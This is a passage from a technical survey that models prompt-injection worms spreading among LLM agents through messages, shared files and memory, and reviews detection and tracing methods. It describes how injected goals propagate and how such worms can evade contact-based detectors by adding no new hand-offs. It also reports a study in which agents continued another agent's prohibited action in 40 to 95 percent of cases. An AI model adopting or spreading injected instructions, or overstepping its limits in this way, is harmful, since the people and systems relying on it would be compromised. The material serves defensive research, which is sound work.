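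The researchers built 36 test settings with 3 to 12 assistants each, lasting 10 to 20 time steps, and scripted who would read and write what. They ran every setting twice on each of four models, with one poisoned document per run. An assistant counted as infected if its memory held the attacker's goal. A stricter count also required its memory to hold how to pass the goal on, and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro this lowered the share of infected assistants from 98 to 71 percent. The researchers had tuned the attack to each model on other settings, so the results apply to a determined attacker. The tuning took 4,002 development jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost.

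*Share-Borne AI Virus* splits each possible infection into encounter, the probability that a document read by a clean assistant carries the attacker's goal, and conversion, the probability that the assistant then adopts it. Conversion ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 depending on the model, while encounter was only 0.18 to 0.55. Their product is the probability that a single reading infects the assistant. If encounter is 0.2 and conversion is 0.7, that probability is 14 percent, and raising conversion to 1 would increase it only to 20 percent. Encounter was low partly because infected assistants did not contaminate everything they wrote. The goal appeared in 69 percent of their documents, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 reproduced it about half as often as the other two models. *AgentWorm*'s trials measured something close to conversion, and its projection relied on assumed encounters.

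To see larger outbreaks, the researchers built three settings, each with 30 assistants, about 190 tasks and three poisoned documents, and ran every model once per setting. They attributed each infection to the last document the assistant had read from an infected source. They could check 24 of these links against a judged document, and 23 of those documents were infected.

| Model | Infected, 36 small settings | Conversion | Infected, 30-assistant runs | R, infected by step 15 (number of agents) | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Median generation interval |
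|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 0.69 | 60–80% | 1.32 (19) | 0.94 | 9 steps |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 0.76 | 77–97% | 2.12 (25) | 0.41 | 10 steps |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 0.94 | 90–100% | 1.57 (30) | 0.57 | 10 steps |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 1.00 | 90–100% | 1.59 (29) | 0.68 | 10 steps |

R began above one on every model and fell below one as clean assistants ran out. It varied less between models than the conversion test might lead one to expect. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the goal from every infected document in that test, but its early R was only slightly higher than Luna's. The generation interval hardly varied, because it depends mainly on how often the script gives each assistant something to do. A step has no fixed length in hours, so nobody can convert ten steps into a warning time for a real office.

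Each R is based on only three runs and at most 30 early infections. A single Kimi-K2.6 assistant infected 19 others, and without it that model's early R would be about 1.4. The size of the population also limited R. In each run, roughly six to ten assistants were infected by step 15, and they had at most 27 others to infect between them, so their average could not have been much above four. The low measured values therefore don't refute *AgentWorm*'s ratio of 21 to 32, which describes a population of 40,000 with new contacts in every cycle.

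Infected assistants also contributed very unequally to these averages. Across the 12 large runs, 53 percent of infected assistants infected no one, and the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of transmissions. Late infection explains only part of this, since 43 percent of assistants infected by step 30, with some 20 steps left to spread the goal, still infected no one. The three largest spreaders infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each was the most widely read assistant in its run.

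Epidemiologists use a dispersion parameter to describe how unevenly cases infect others. It falls below one when a few cases cause most of the infections. It was 0.37 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.62 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with estimates of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19. Infections were not concentrated in this way on Luna, where no assistant infected more than three others. Someone who investigates a single infected agent on a Kimi-like network will quite likely find that it has infected no others, and could wrongly conclude that the injection does not spread.

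### Why uniform mixing overstates speed

The number of infected assistants in the large runs rose roughly linearly, by about one every two steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this to the limited number of encounters and the shrinking pool of clean assistants. The shrinking pool alone might explain it. Early R averaged 1.66 across all four models. If three starting assistants each infect 1.66 others, and those do the same, the total reaches about 16 after two generations and all 30 after three. Exponential growth can't last long in a population this small, but it might last longer in a larger one.

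Still, growth will probably be slower than the basic SIS equation predicts. The equation assumes uniform mixing, in which every agent is equally likely to meet every other, but real agents mostly deal with the same few partners. In a ring where each agent contacts only its two neighbours, an infection that starts at one point can gain at most two agents per cycle, one at each end of the infected stretch, however contagious it is. Agents in the middle of the stretch could still reach uninfected agents under uniform mixing, but in the ring they can send the worm only to agents that already have it.

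The large settings lay between these extremes. Their overlapping social circles made them about twice as clustered as random networks of the same size. Hubs can have the opposite effect from clusters, since an infected scheduler with 100 contacts starts an outbreak faster than the average agent would. In the 36 small settings, pooled over the four models, the researchers found practically no correlation between the spread and group size, number of contacts or several other features of the network. This provides little evidence about the eigenvalue threshold in large networks, because the settings were small and the script guaranteed that the infection could reach everybody.

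Some experiments make uniform mixing true by design. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, mention Agent Smith, a 2024 study by Gu, Zheng and colleagues in which a malicious image spread through a simulated population of agents that interacted in pairs. Suppose that each round pairs the agents at random, with one speaker and one listener, and that a share c of them is infected. The speaker is infected and the listener clean in a share c(1 − c) of pairs. If the listener catches the infection with probability q, then c rises in each round by

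q × c(1 − c)/2

This is the SI equation with β = q/2, because there is one listener for every two agents. Growth is exponential at first, and Gu and colleagues announce exponential spread in their title. Their result is hard to apply to an office where Ana's assistant writes to Ben's every morning and never to a stranger.

### Epidemic accounts of agent failure

Two other papers from 2026 use epidemic models for failures that need no attacker. Wu and colleagues at Tencent were prompted by incidents in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through message boards. They ask how unsafe behaviour that few agents would invent could become common. In their model, a session is susceptible, exposed, infected or recovered. R0 is the number of sessions to which an infected session passes its work before somebody corrects or isolates it, multiplied by the probability that the recipient continues the unsafe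 behaviour.

Their experiment measured part of that second factor. They gave agents a half-finished task in which another model had been about to do something prohibited, and told them to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four models, agents carried out the prohibited action in 40 to 95 percent of cases. They did so somewhat less often when a user asked for the action directly, and in only 0 to 5 percent of cases on normal tasks. No agent passed the behaviour on, so the experiment shows susceptibility but not a chain of infections. The results do suggest that an agent's good record on its own tasks is weak evidence that it would refuse to continue another agent's prohibited task.

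The model is also useful below the threshold, where R0 is less than one. Each introduction then infects 1/(1 − R0) sessions on average, including the first, which gives two sessions at an R0 of 0.5 and ten at 0.9. A worm that cannot sustain itself may still produce a cluster large enough to detect or to cause harm.

*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) studies how a false claim spreads among agents that share answers. Its most useful result is that the effect of adding links to a network depends on how infected agents send the claim. If an infected agent sends it over every link at a fixed rate, R rises as links are added. If the agent divides a fixed number of messages among its contacts, each new link leaves fewer messages for the others, and R stays the same at any network density, provided all agents are equally susceptible. *AgentWorm*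 makes the first assumption and finds faster spread when it raises the number of contacts. An agent that posts to a shared channel probably resembles the first case, and one that works through a limited queue of emails probably resembles the second.

Niu and colleagues also ran 21,000 simulations on networks of 32 agents, counting an outbreak whenever at least seven agents took up the claim. In one series with a fixed rate per link, outbreaks occurred in 4.6 percent of runs at an R of 0.64 and in 19.6 percent at an R of 1.2. Outbreaks were more likely above the threshold of one, but most runs still didn't produce one. In a company with a few dozen agents, a worm with an R above one may well die out by chance before anyone sees it.

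Their test with a real model, grok-4.3, used six agents and 36 invented tasks. As the number of neighbours rose from two to four to five, the average number that accepted the first agent's false claim rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. The share of exposed neighbours that accepted it was a third in every network because of how the test was designed. The researchers told each agent how reliable its own source and its neighbour's claim were, and in all 420 decisions the model chose whichever had the higher number. The false claim had the higher number for two of the six agents. The test confirms that more exposure produces more infections when nothing else changes, but it cannot be used to estimate how gullible agents are.

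Cutting links to slow a worm also leaves agents less able to check one another's answers. Niu and colleagues calculate, as an illustration, that in a network of 32 agents that are each right 65 percent of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours for a majority vote to be right 90 percent of the time. If the agents are likely enough to accept a false claim, no network with that many links can keep the claim's spread below the threshold.

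### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

In the basic models, an infection persists only in its hosts, and curing them ends it. Agent worms also persist in documents. In one large run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a document from step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Those 14 infections and the ones they led to made up 22 of the run's 30. In another run, an assistant resisted a poisoned document, but the document stayed in circulation and later infected three other assistants. Those three and the assistants downstream of them made up 25 of the run's 28 infections. One line of infection paused for 23 steps before resuming, and a defender who watched only the number of new cases might have declared it extinct during the pause.

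Cholera poses a similar problem because its bacteria survive in water, and epidemiologists have models with a separate term for this reservoir. The SIS equation in *AgentWorm* has no such term. Its recovery rate covers only cleaned agents, so it would overstate the benefit of cleaning agents if poisoned files remained.

Recovery also differs from that of most diseases because infection gives an agent no immunity. Wu and colleagues let recovered sessions become susceptible again, and an assistant whose memory has just been erased can catch the same injection from the next infected file. Agents also don't seem to recover on their own. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, infected assistants kept the goal in memory at a rate of about 100 percent throughout the tracking period of up to 15 steps. The SIR model, which assumes lasting immunity, applies only after someone has changed the agent or its software.

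Finally, people differ in age, health and past exposure, whereas thousands of agents may run the same model with the same default settings. Wu and colleagues point out that shared models and prompts can make failures cluster, which breaks the assumption that exposures are independent. But copies of one model don't always behave alike. One assistant running GPT-5.6 Luna read six infected versions of documents and never adopted the goal, while others on the same model did. Defenders can also use uniformity in a way that isn't possible with disease. They could give every copy a new model version, or the short warning that made agents almost immune in the *Mind Viruses* experiments, on the same afternoon, and this could reduce R from well above one to nearly zero.

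## The record of who passed what to whom

Researchers could calculate R for their simulated offices because they had kept everything each assistant read and wrote. A defender has only the logs that ordinary software keeps. Those logs can show a good deal about which assistants were in contact, but much less about which one infected another.

### Contact graph and transmission tree

A contact graph includes every agent that could pass material to another, infected or not. The transmission tree is the part of that graph along which the infection spread, linking each infected agent to the one that infected it.

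Suppose the village hall takes on two more volunteers, Dan and Ella. One morning Ana's assistant writes to Ben's at 9:00, Chloe's at 9:20, Dan's at 9:40 and Ella's at 10:00. Ben's assistant writes to Chloe's at 9:10, Chloe's writes to Dan's at 9:30, and Dan's writes to Ella's at 9:50. By lunchtime all five assistants are infected, and Ana's was the first.

Ben's assistant must have caught the infection from Ana's, the only one that wrote to it. The other three each received two messages, either of which could have infected them, so 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 different trees fit the same log. In one tree, Ana's assistant infected the other four directly. In another, the infection passed from Ana's assistant to Ben's, then Chloe's, Dan's and Ella's, a chain of four hops. The difference matters because only Ana's assistant passed the injection on in the first tree, so the injection may not be able to spread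 any further.

Knowing when each agent became infected would rule out some of the trees. If the memory file of Chloe's assistant changed at 9:12, Ben's message must have caused the change, because Ana's had not yet arrived. For this reason Xie (2005), in *A Spatiotemporal Event Correlation Approach to Computer Security*, added time to the contact graph of a computer network by giving each machine a separate point at each moment. Xie also distinguished connections that carried a worm from the far fewer that infected a new machine, since a worm often attacks machines that already have it.

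### Documents as links between agents

Agents can also pass material to each other without sending messages. Ben's assistant might save a rota in a shared folder on Monday, and Ella's might open it on Friday. A contact graph can record this if it includes both agents and documents, with a link from document to agent for each read and from agent to document for each write. *Share-Borne AI Virus* uses this kind of graph for simulated offices in which the agents sent each other no direct messages.

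The record has to list the links in time order and count each edit as a new version of the document. Otherwise, an assistant that opened a shared rota on Sunday would appear to have read instructions that somebody added on Monday.

Memory and retrieval fit into the same graph. A memory file links an agent to its own later sessions. A retrieval store links everyone whose text it holds to every agent that searches it. The retrieval software chooses the passages, so an agent's log may show that it ran a search without showing which documents it read. If a defender logged only messages, an agent infected by any of these routes would appear to have no infected contact, and its infection would look like a new attack from outside.

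Security researchers call the history of a piece of data its provenance. Jiang, Walters and colleagues (2005), in *Provenance-Aware Tracing of Worm Break-in and Contaminations*, tracked it by giving each program that outsiders could reach a "colour", which then spread to the programs it started and the files it wrote. An investigator who found a damaged file could see from its colour where the worm had broken in. Colours would be less informative for agents, because a model's whole prompt can influence what it writes. If each document had its own colour, an assistant that read 20 documents and then drafted a letter would give the letter all 20 colours. That would narrow the search to those 20 documents but would not show which one carried the injection.

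### What agent software records

Software engineers use tracing to follow a request from one program to another. Each operation produces a "span", a record of what happened, when it started and ended, and which operation caused it. All the spans from one request share a trace identifier, so an engineer can assemble them into a tree.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises such records, is extending them to agents. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers calls to agents, and its *Gen AI* lists fields for an agent's identifier, name and version and for the conversation it is part of. According to Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, the conventions were still marked as in development in late August 2026 and had no official release.

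Two other standards govern the exchanges themselves. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to call tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A) to give one another tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an A2A task as a unit of work with its own identifier, a context identifier, a history and any documents it produced. Together, the three standards would record some hand-offs much better than others.

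| Hand-off | Most useful fields | What the fields leave out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent gives another agent a task through A2A | Message, task and context identifiers | What the second agent does with the material later |
| An agent reads a file through MCP | Address of the file | Which version of the file it read |
| An agent writes a file through an MCP tool | Name of the tool | Address of the file, unless the log includes the tool's arguments |
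| An agent reads its own memory file directly from disk | None in MCP or A2A | The whole event |
| A person forwards a file | None | The whole event |

The version of MCP released on 28 July (Model Context Protocol, 2026) makes some of this easier to log. Requests sent over the web must now include the tool's name in a header, outside the body of the message, so a company that routes its agents' requests through a gateway can record which tools they use without opening the contents. The changelog also recommends, but does not require, that each request name the program that sent it. The example in the release announcement is "my-app", version 1.0. If a company runs 500 copies of my-app, all of them will send the same name.

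Other changes in the same release make a defender's work harder. MCP no longer has session identifiers, which used to group the requests from one connection. It also lets agents save copies of files they have read. An agent that rereads its saved copy sends no new request, so the server logs only one read even if the agent reads the file ten times.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now specifies the names of the fields that carry trace identifiers, so that products from different developers can read them. According to the MCP team, a trace can start in the user's application, follow a tool call to the server, and continue to whatever the server calls next. MCP is also phasing out its own logging feature and directs developers to OpenTelemetry instead.

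### Where the record stops

Many installations keep no trace. The developer Kludex (2026) proposed adding tracing to MCP's Python software, with the tracing code required but inactive until the user set up somewhere to send the records. Greptime (2026), a database company, notes that OpenTelemetry's add-on for OpenAI's models captures the text of prompts and answers only if the developer asks for it. Spread-based detection needs the spans but not this text.

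Developers who do keep traces may link them in their own way. According to the Drupal proposal *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, the web-publishing system connects an agent's calls to those of its sub-agents through undocumented, unmaintained labels. Every program that displays the trail has to decode these labels itself, and no existing program could read the most recently added one.

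Even a complete trace normally ends when the request does. If Ben's assistant saves the rota on Monday and Ella's assistant reads it on Friday, the two events belong to separate traces and separate conversations. A defender could connect them by the file's address if both logs contain it.

Traces also tend to end at the boundary between organisations. An early version of Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* explains that A2A is designed to let agents cooperate without seeing each other's internal state. A company can see that it sent a task to a supplier's agent and got a result back, but not which other agents the supplier consulted. Google's *A2A Extensions* describes an add-on that nests the second agent's trace inside the first agent's, but this works only if both agents support it and the supplier is willing to reveal how its agents work.

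The largest gap in the record may come from people sharing files themselves. Ella downloads a report that her assistant wrote and sends it from her phone to a friend, who gives it to another assistant. The first assistant's log ends with the finished report, the second's begins with an uploaded file, and none of the three standards has a field that connects them.

### Tracing an outbreak back to its start

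Investigators have sometimes reconstructed a transmission tree from traffic alone. According to the technology blog Freedom to Tinker, Abhishek Kumar, Vern Paxson and Nick Weaver worked out with some precision who infected whom when the Witty worm spread in March 2004. Witty sent packets to random internet addresses, and some reached a monitored region that contained no real computers and made up 0.4 percent of all valid addresses. An agent worm that writes to its hosts' usual correspondents would leave no traffic in such a region.

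The "random moonwalk" needs only a log of connections. Xie, Sekar and colleagues, in *Worm Origin Identification Using Random Moonwalks*, designed it to find the earliest infections in an outbreak by walking backward through the log:

1. Pick a connection at random.
2. Find all the connections that reached its sender during a set period beforehand, and pick one of those at random.
3. Continue in the same way from the new connection, until there is no earlier one within the period or the walk reaches a maximum length.
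4. Repeat the whole walk thousands of times and count how often each connection comes up. The most frequent ones are the likeliest early infections.

In the village hall, with a 30-minute period, a walk might start from Dan's 9:50 message to Ella. Dan's assistant had received messages from Chloe's and Ana's assistants in the previous half hour. If the walk follows Chloe's message, it can go on to Ben's 9:10 message and then to Ana's 9:00 message, where it stops because nobody had written to Ana. Over many walks, Ana's message to Ben comes up 39 percent of the time, more than any other, and each of the two messages to Ella comes up 14 percent.

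The walks point to Ana no matter which of the eight trees is correct. But they would also point to Ana if no assistant were infected, because they use only the log. The method can find a worm only if the worm's own connections change the overall pattern.

Conventional worms often change the pattern of connections between machines. Xie took four hours of traffic among 8,040 computers on a university network, added the connections of an artificial worm that infected about 800 of them, and ran 10,000 random walks backward in time through the recorded connections. Of the ten connections the walks crossed most often, seven or eight had infected a new machine, though only about 800 of the more than 1.4 million connections had done so. In a test with a slow worm, which made one attempt every 50 seconds, 35 of the top 60 connections were real infections, and the walks identified the machine where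 the outbreak had begun.

Xie compared the walks with an imaginary detector that had a complete list of infected machines and picked 100 connections between them at random. Few of those connections had spread the infection, since most were repeat attacks or normal traffic. The walks did much better because they favour connections that led, directly or indirectly, to a large amount of later traffic.

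That advantage depends on how computers normally behave. An infected computer sends more connections than it receives, so walks tend to reach it. Most uninfected computers are clients, which contact servers but seldom receive connections, so walks through normal traffic soon end. But email assistants receive messages about as often as they send them, so walks through their ordinary email could go on for a long time, and a worm would stand out less.

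Xie also simulated worms that did not scan at random. When each infected computer contacted each of its usual contacts once, 75 of the top 100 connections were real infections. The figure fell to 6 for a worm that attacked only uninfected computers from a prepared list, with each infected computer making at most two attempts. Xie considered such a worm hard to build because the infected computers would have to coordinate. An agent worm that travels inside replies would be even less conspicuous without any coordination.

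The waiting period is also hard to set. In the university tests, the best setting ranged from about 7 to 53 minutes, with longer periods for slower worms. But a poisoned file can go unread for weeks, and a waiting period that long would include so much ordinary activity that the walks would stray from the attack's path.

When Xie removed the records from the parts of the university network that produced the most traffic, accuracy fell by only about 5 percent, even with 60 percent of the traffic gone. Removing the parts where the first infections had occurred did more harm, but in one test the branches that remained visible led back to the unmonitored area, so investigators could tell where to look. A company that has logs only for its own network might likewise learn which supplier an agent worm came from, though not who started it.

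### The privacy of metadata

Metadata is information about a communication other than its contents, such as the sender, the recipient and the time. Xie preferred connection records to full copies of the traffic partly because they are smaller and copying the contents might violate users' privacy. The privacy argument is stronger for agents, because their prompts may contain a person's medical letters, bank statements and half-finished emails. An employer that logs only hand-offs can look for an outbreak without reading those documents.

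But metadata can also be revealing. If Ella's assistant writes to a divorce lawyer on Tuesday and a letting agent on Wednesday, her employer can guess that she may be separating and moving out without reading the messages. File addresses are close to content, because people give files descriptive names. OpenTelemetry's *MCP* page uses the address of a customer database as an example value for the address field. Making the log more useful for tracing also makes it more intrusive. A permanent identifier for every agent and months of stored records would help a defender find a dormant worm, but they would also help anyone else who obtained the log reconstruct the working life of each agent's owner.

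In *Forensic Analysis for Epidemic Attacks in Federated Networks*, Xie, Sekar and colleagues considered traffic records too sensitive for competing network operators to pool, even without the contents. They adapted the moonwalk so that each operator keeps its own log. When a walk reaches a connection that came from another operator's network, the first operator sends that record to the second, which continues the walk in its own log. Both had already recorded the connection, so neither learns anything about the other's internal traffic. In tests, the operators together traced outbreaks about as well as one investigator with all the records could have. Two companies whose agents exchange A2A messages might be able to do the same, since both sides see the same message identifier. But if an employee carried the infected file from one company to the other, neither would have a record of the transfer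 to send.

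## Fan-out: how many others an agent reaches

An agent's fan-out, the number of other agents it reaches directly, is the easiest number to get from a log of hand-offs. Early worm detectors depended on fan-out because an infected computer usually tried to connect to as many machines as it could. An infected agent may behave differently, and "reaches" can mean three quantities that are easy to confuse.

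Suppose Ana's assistant sends twelve emails on Monday to five people. It has written to four of them every week for a year and has never written to the fifth, a caterer. The emails infect two of the recipients' assistants with an injection. Ana's assistant has made five contacts, one of them new, and caused two infections. R is an average of the infections, but a mail log shows only the contacts. The number of infections need not rise with the number of contacts, since on an ordinary Monday the assistant might send the same twelve emails to the same five people and infect nobody.

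"New" also needs a definition. One detector below stores only a machine's last five contacts, while another stores all its contacts in a day. An email to someone the machine has contacted before may therefore count as new for one detector but not the other.

### Delaying unfamiliar contacts

In *Throttling Viruses* (2002), Williamson proposed slowing worms automatically because they spread much faster than people could respond. An infected machine contacts many different machines very quickly, whereas a healthy one makes connections more slowly and often returns to machines it has contacted recently. The throttle therefore limits only the rate of connections to new machines.

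As Schechter, Jung and Berger (2004) explain in *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections*, the throttle keeps a list of up to five machines that a computer has contacted recently and lets connections to those machines through at once. When the list is full, a request to contact any other machine joins a queue. Once a second, the throttle drops the least recently used machine from the list and releases one request from the queue, along with any others for the same destination. If the queue overflows, the throttle blocks all further new contacts. A worm that tried 100 new machines a second would reach at most about 60 in a minute instead of 6,000, and fewer once its queue overflowed.

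Twycross and Williamson (2003), in *Implementing and testing a virus throttle*, turned the idea into a working program. In their tests, the program stopped the spread of a real worm, Nimda-D, in under a second. In 2003, Williamson also published an email version, which delays messages to unfamiliar recipients.

*Virus throttling for instant messaging* may describe the version of throttling most relevant to agents. It examined malware that spreads through users' lists of friends. Throttling greatly reduced the malware's effects, even though the malware contacts only people the user knows. A throttle with a short memory can slow this kind of spread because it counts a friend as a new contact if the user and friend have not been in touch recently.

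Throttling also slows healthy machines. Schechter and colleagues tested it on two recordings of traffic from a medium-sized internet provider. The throttle detected five of the 12 infected machines and unnecessarily slowed 84 of the 404 machines active in April 2003 (21 percent) and 59 of the 451 active in January 2004 (13 percent). An ordinary web page can cause a delay if its pictures come from ten different servers. A worm can also stay below the limit by scanning slowly. One slow scanner contacted 526 machines before the throttle blocked it.

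### The threshold random walk

A worm that guesses addresses will often try one where no machine answers. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) uses these failures to detect scanning, in which a machine tries many addresses in search of victims. Its method, the threshold random walk, keeps a running ratio for each machine of how likely its results would be if it were scanning to how likely they would be if it were harmless. It counts only the first contact with each address.

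Suppose that a harmless machine's first contacts succeed with probability 0.8 and a scanning machine's with probability 0.2. The ratio starts at one and changes with each first contact:

- A failure multiplies it by 0.8/0.2 = 4.
- A success multiplies it by 0.2/0.8 = 1/4.

The detector raises an alarm when the ratio reaches 99 and declares the machine harmless when it falls to 1/99. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 4, and each success cancels one failure. Three failures in a row give 4³ = 64, which is too low for an alarm, but a fourth gives 4⁴ = 256. If a machine fails twice, succeeds once and then fails three more times, the alarm comes at the sixth contact.

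Jung and colleagues used the statistician Abraham Wald's method to set the threshold at 99, dividing the detection rate they wanted, 0.99, by the false alarm rate they wanted, 0.01. A scanning machine is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless one to produce any series of results that triggers the alarm. Harmless machines can therefore trigger it at most about one time in 99. This guarantee assumes that the result of one contact does not affect the next, and that the two success rates are right.

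Jung and colleagues tested the method on a day of incoming connections at each of two research laboratories, and compared it with two existing detection programs, Bro and Snort. At the larger laboratory, which had about 6,000 computers, they obtained these results:

| Detector | Condition for an alarm | Scanners found | Alarms that were correct | Average addresses contacted before alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
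| Threshold random walk | Ratio reaches 99 | 96% | 96% | 4.1 |
| Bro | 20 addresses, counting only failures for some services | 15% | 100% | 21.4 |
| Snort | 5 addresses within 60 seconds | 13% | 62% | 14.1 |

These figures probably make the random walk look better than it is. Nobody had a complete list of the real scanners, so Jung and colleagues counted a machine as a suspected scanner if it failed to connect to at least 80 percent of the addresses it tried. They admit that using this list to test a detector that looks for failed connections is nearly circular. Bro also had an advantage, because they accepted all of its alerts as correct.

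Schechter and colleagues adapted the random walk to machines that start out healthy and become infected later. The original stops observing a machine after declaring it harmless. If it continued, a long run of successes would push the ratio so low that a later infection would take many failures to detect. Their version never lets the ratio fall below one, so successes before the infection don't delay detection. A detector for agents would need the same change, because an assistant may have worked normally for months before it reads a poisoned email.

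They also chose stricter settings, under which each failure triples the ratio and the alarm threshold is 0.99/0.00005 = 19,800. Nine failures in a row give 3⁹ = 19,683, just below the threshold, so an alarm takes at least ten failures. On the internet provider's traffic, this test found 11 of the 12 infected machines, including four of the five with email worms. It raised 34 alarms in all. Of the other 23, 17 were for file-sharing programs, which also contact many machines that don't answer, and six were for harmless web and mail traffic.

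### Email volume and recipient groups

Email worms usually take addresses from the victim's own files, so fewer of their contacts fail. Gupta and Sekar (2003), in *An approach for detecting self-propagating email using anomaly detection*, looked for increases in email volume instead. Their detector counts the messages sent by each user and across the whole network, over periods from 0.8 seconds to about 83 minutes. It raises an alarm when a count exceeds the range it recorded during training. Short periods catch sudden bursts, and long ones catch slower growth that normal variation would hide over a few seconds.

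Gupta and Sekar simulated offices of 400, 800 and 1,600 people and released worms that sent between 4 and 64 copies of themselves from each victim. The detector caught every worm. Worms with a high fan-out triggered the alarm while only a minority of computers were infected, but some that sent few copies after a long delay had infected most of the network before they triggered it. Splitting a large mailing into messages with a normal number of recipients did not help a worm, since the total volume stayed the same.

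The detector raised about 0.38 false alarms an hour. When Gupta and Sekar required more than three alarms within two seconds, the false alarms disappeared and the detector still caught every worm. In a second experiment, with real mail software and worms designed by an outside team, it caught all seven outbreaks that other defences had failed to contain. But the ordinary email in both experiments came from simulated people, and Gupta and Sekar warn that real email varies more. A volume alarm also cannot identify which messages are infected. In the second experiment, the planned response was to shut down the mail system.

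Stolfo, Li and colleagues used real email from 15 volunteers in *Detecting Viral Propagations Using Email Behavior Profiles*. Their Email Mining Toolkit learns which recipients a user normally writes to together. If a user has emailed {A, B, C}, {A, B} and {A, B, D}, the toolkit stores the groups {A, B, C} and {A, B, D}. An email to C and D together counts as a violation, even though the user has written to each of them before. A worm that picks addresses at random will probably cause such violations, for example by sending the same message to a user's boss and drinking companions.

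The toolkit combines these groups with a measure of how much the user's mix of recipients has changed recently. Stolfo and colleagues trained it on the first 80 percent of each volunteer's email and inserted simulated worm messages into the rest. It caught 95 percent of worm messages with four recipients, 74 percent of those with two, and none of those with one, because a single familiar recipient always fits into some existing group. At the same settings, it wrongly flagged about 8 percent of ordinary emails with attachments.

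A third measure, the rate at which a user writes to different people, improved the best result for outgoing mail to 99 percent detection with 0.9 percent false positives. Detection fell to 60 percent when the worm sent one message every five days. In a separate analysis of eight users, how often a user wrote to each recipient changed by a statistically significant amount in about 60 percent of comparisons between neighbouring periods. If an assistant's choice of recipients reflects its user's habits, a change in those recipients would therefore be weak evidence of infection.

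### When every contact succeeds

Failed contacts are probably the least useful of these signals for finding an agent worm, because an infected assistant that writes to its user's colleagues has valid addresses for all of them. The threshold random walk would count four successful first contacts as strong evidence that the assistant was harmless, even if all four recipients became infected.

A contact can also succeed when the infection fails. If the recipient's assistant ignores the hidden instructions, the email has still arrived, and the assistant may well send a polite reply. Schechter and colleagues acknowledge that their method is unlikely to detect a worm that uses addresses its host has already contacted. They pair the random walk with a rate limiter that takes one credit from a machine for each new contact and returns two if the contact succeeds, so an agent worm would gain credit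 with every email that got an answer.

Jung, Milito and Paxson later applied Wald's method to the rate of new contacts (*On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms*, 2008). Their method doesn't rely on failed connections, but it still requires the worm to contact new machines unusually fast. An agent worm in a small office might have only five other agents to reach and a week to do it, so it could spread too slowly to be detected this way.

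Detectors that count contacts should work best against worms that send extra messages, as the forwarding version of Morris II did. A throttle could delay a burst of such emails, and the toolkit might flag an unusual combination of recipients. The toolkit would be less effective against the reply version because, as Stolfo and colleagues note, a worm that replies to everyone on a message may fit the user's normal groups.

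The worm in *AgentWorm* adds messages when it has to persuade a newcomer, but it can also attach the instructions to any reply or tool result that it posts in a shared channel, which leaves the number of posts unchanged. A post in a channel with 200 members appears as one message in the sender's log, though it may expose 200 agents. To measure fan-out in a channel, a defender needs to know which agents read the post.

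### Infection that adds no contacts

*Share-Borne AI Virus* is the hardest test of the premise that spreading makes agents pass on things they otherwise would not. Its script fixes every hand-off in advance, so the assistants decide only what the documents contain.

If the script is run twice, once with a poisoned document and once without, the two logs of reads and writes are identical, leaving aside calls to outside servers. A detector that uses only these logs therefore gives the same result for both runs. Its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate, which is no better than chance. Counting new contacts or learning recipient groups would not help, because those numbers come from the same logs. Only the weak form of the premise holds, since the infection still changes what the documents contain.

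The script guarantees this result, so we cannot infer from the study how often real infections would leave contacts unchanged. A real user might notice a strange sentence in a handover note, send the note back and ask for another. Infected assistants might also send files to people without being asked, if their software allowed it. But the experiment shows that a worm can reach most of a group without causing any extra hand-offs between assistants.

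In the main version of the attack, the only new kind of contact was the upload to the attacker's server. OpenClaw, the software in the experiment, lets agents fetch pages from public sites by default and has no list of approved sites. Each infected assistant would add one unfamiliar server to its contacts and then keep returning to it. One new contact is too few to trigger a throttle, and the random walk would include only a single success.

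The calls are easier to notice across the whole group, because one assistant after another begins to use the same unknown server. A harmless event can look similar, such as a company adopting a new online tool that everyone's assistant starts using that week. The study also describes a version of the attack without a server, in which assistants reproduce the instructions from memory and lose some of the wording. This version would spread less reliably, but it would add no contacts.

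### Agents that normally reach many others

Some agents have a high fan-out because their job requires it. A coordinating agent may give tasks to 100 others every morning, and a mail server or web crawler contacts far more machines than that. In the random walk's test at the larger laboratory, 33 of 2,811 harmless machines set off the alarm, and 29 of those were web crawlers or proxies, which pass on requests for many users.

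A single limit for all agents would work badly, because a limit low enough to catch an assistant that suddenly writes to 40 strangers would also flag the coordinator every morning when it writes to 100 agents. Comparing each agent with its own past avoids this problem, but an infected coordinator can then send the injection to all 100 agents without exceeding its usual fan-out. Stolfo and colleagues describe a user who steadily writes to many different people as the best victim for a virus, because that user's normal behaviour already resembles an outbreak.

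Administrators often deal with false alarms by exempting busy machines. Schechter and colleagues suggest exempting mail servers or giving them a much higher threshold, and Jung and colleagues suggest requiring stronger evidence before blocking crawlers and proxies. Exempting busy agents could mean missing the largest spreaders, which in *Share-Borne AI Virus* were the widely read assistants that an administrator would be most tempted to exempt.

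Fan-out may be more useful for deciding what to inspect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* proposes screening the most widely shared documents first, because a few documents account for much of the spread. A company could do this without deciding whether a document's popularity was suspicious. It would still have to read the text, and it would probably miss an injection that moved through a series of documents with only one reader each.

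## Depth: how long the chains of transmission grow

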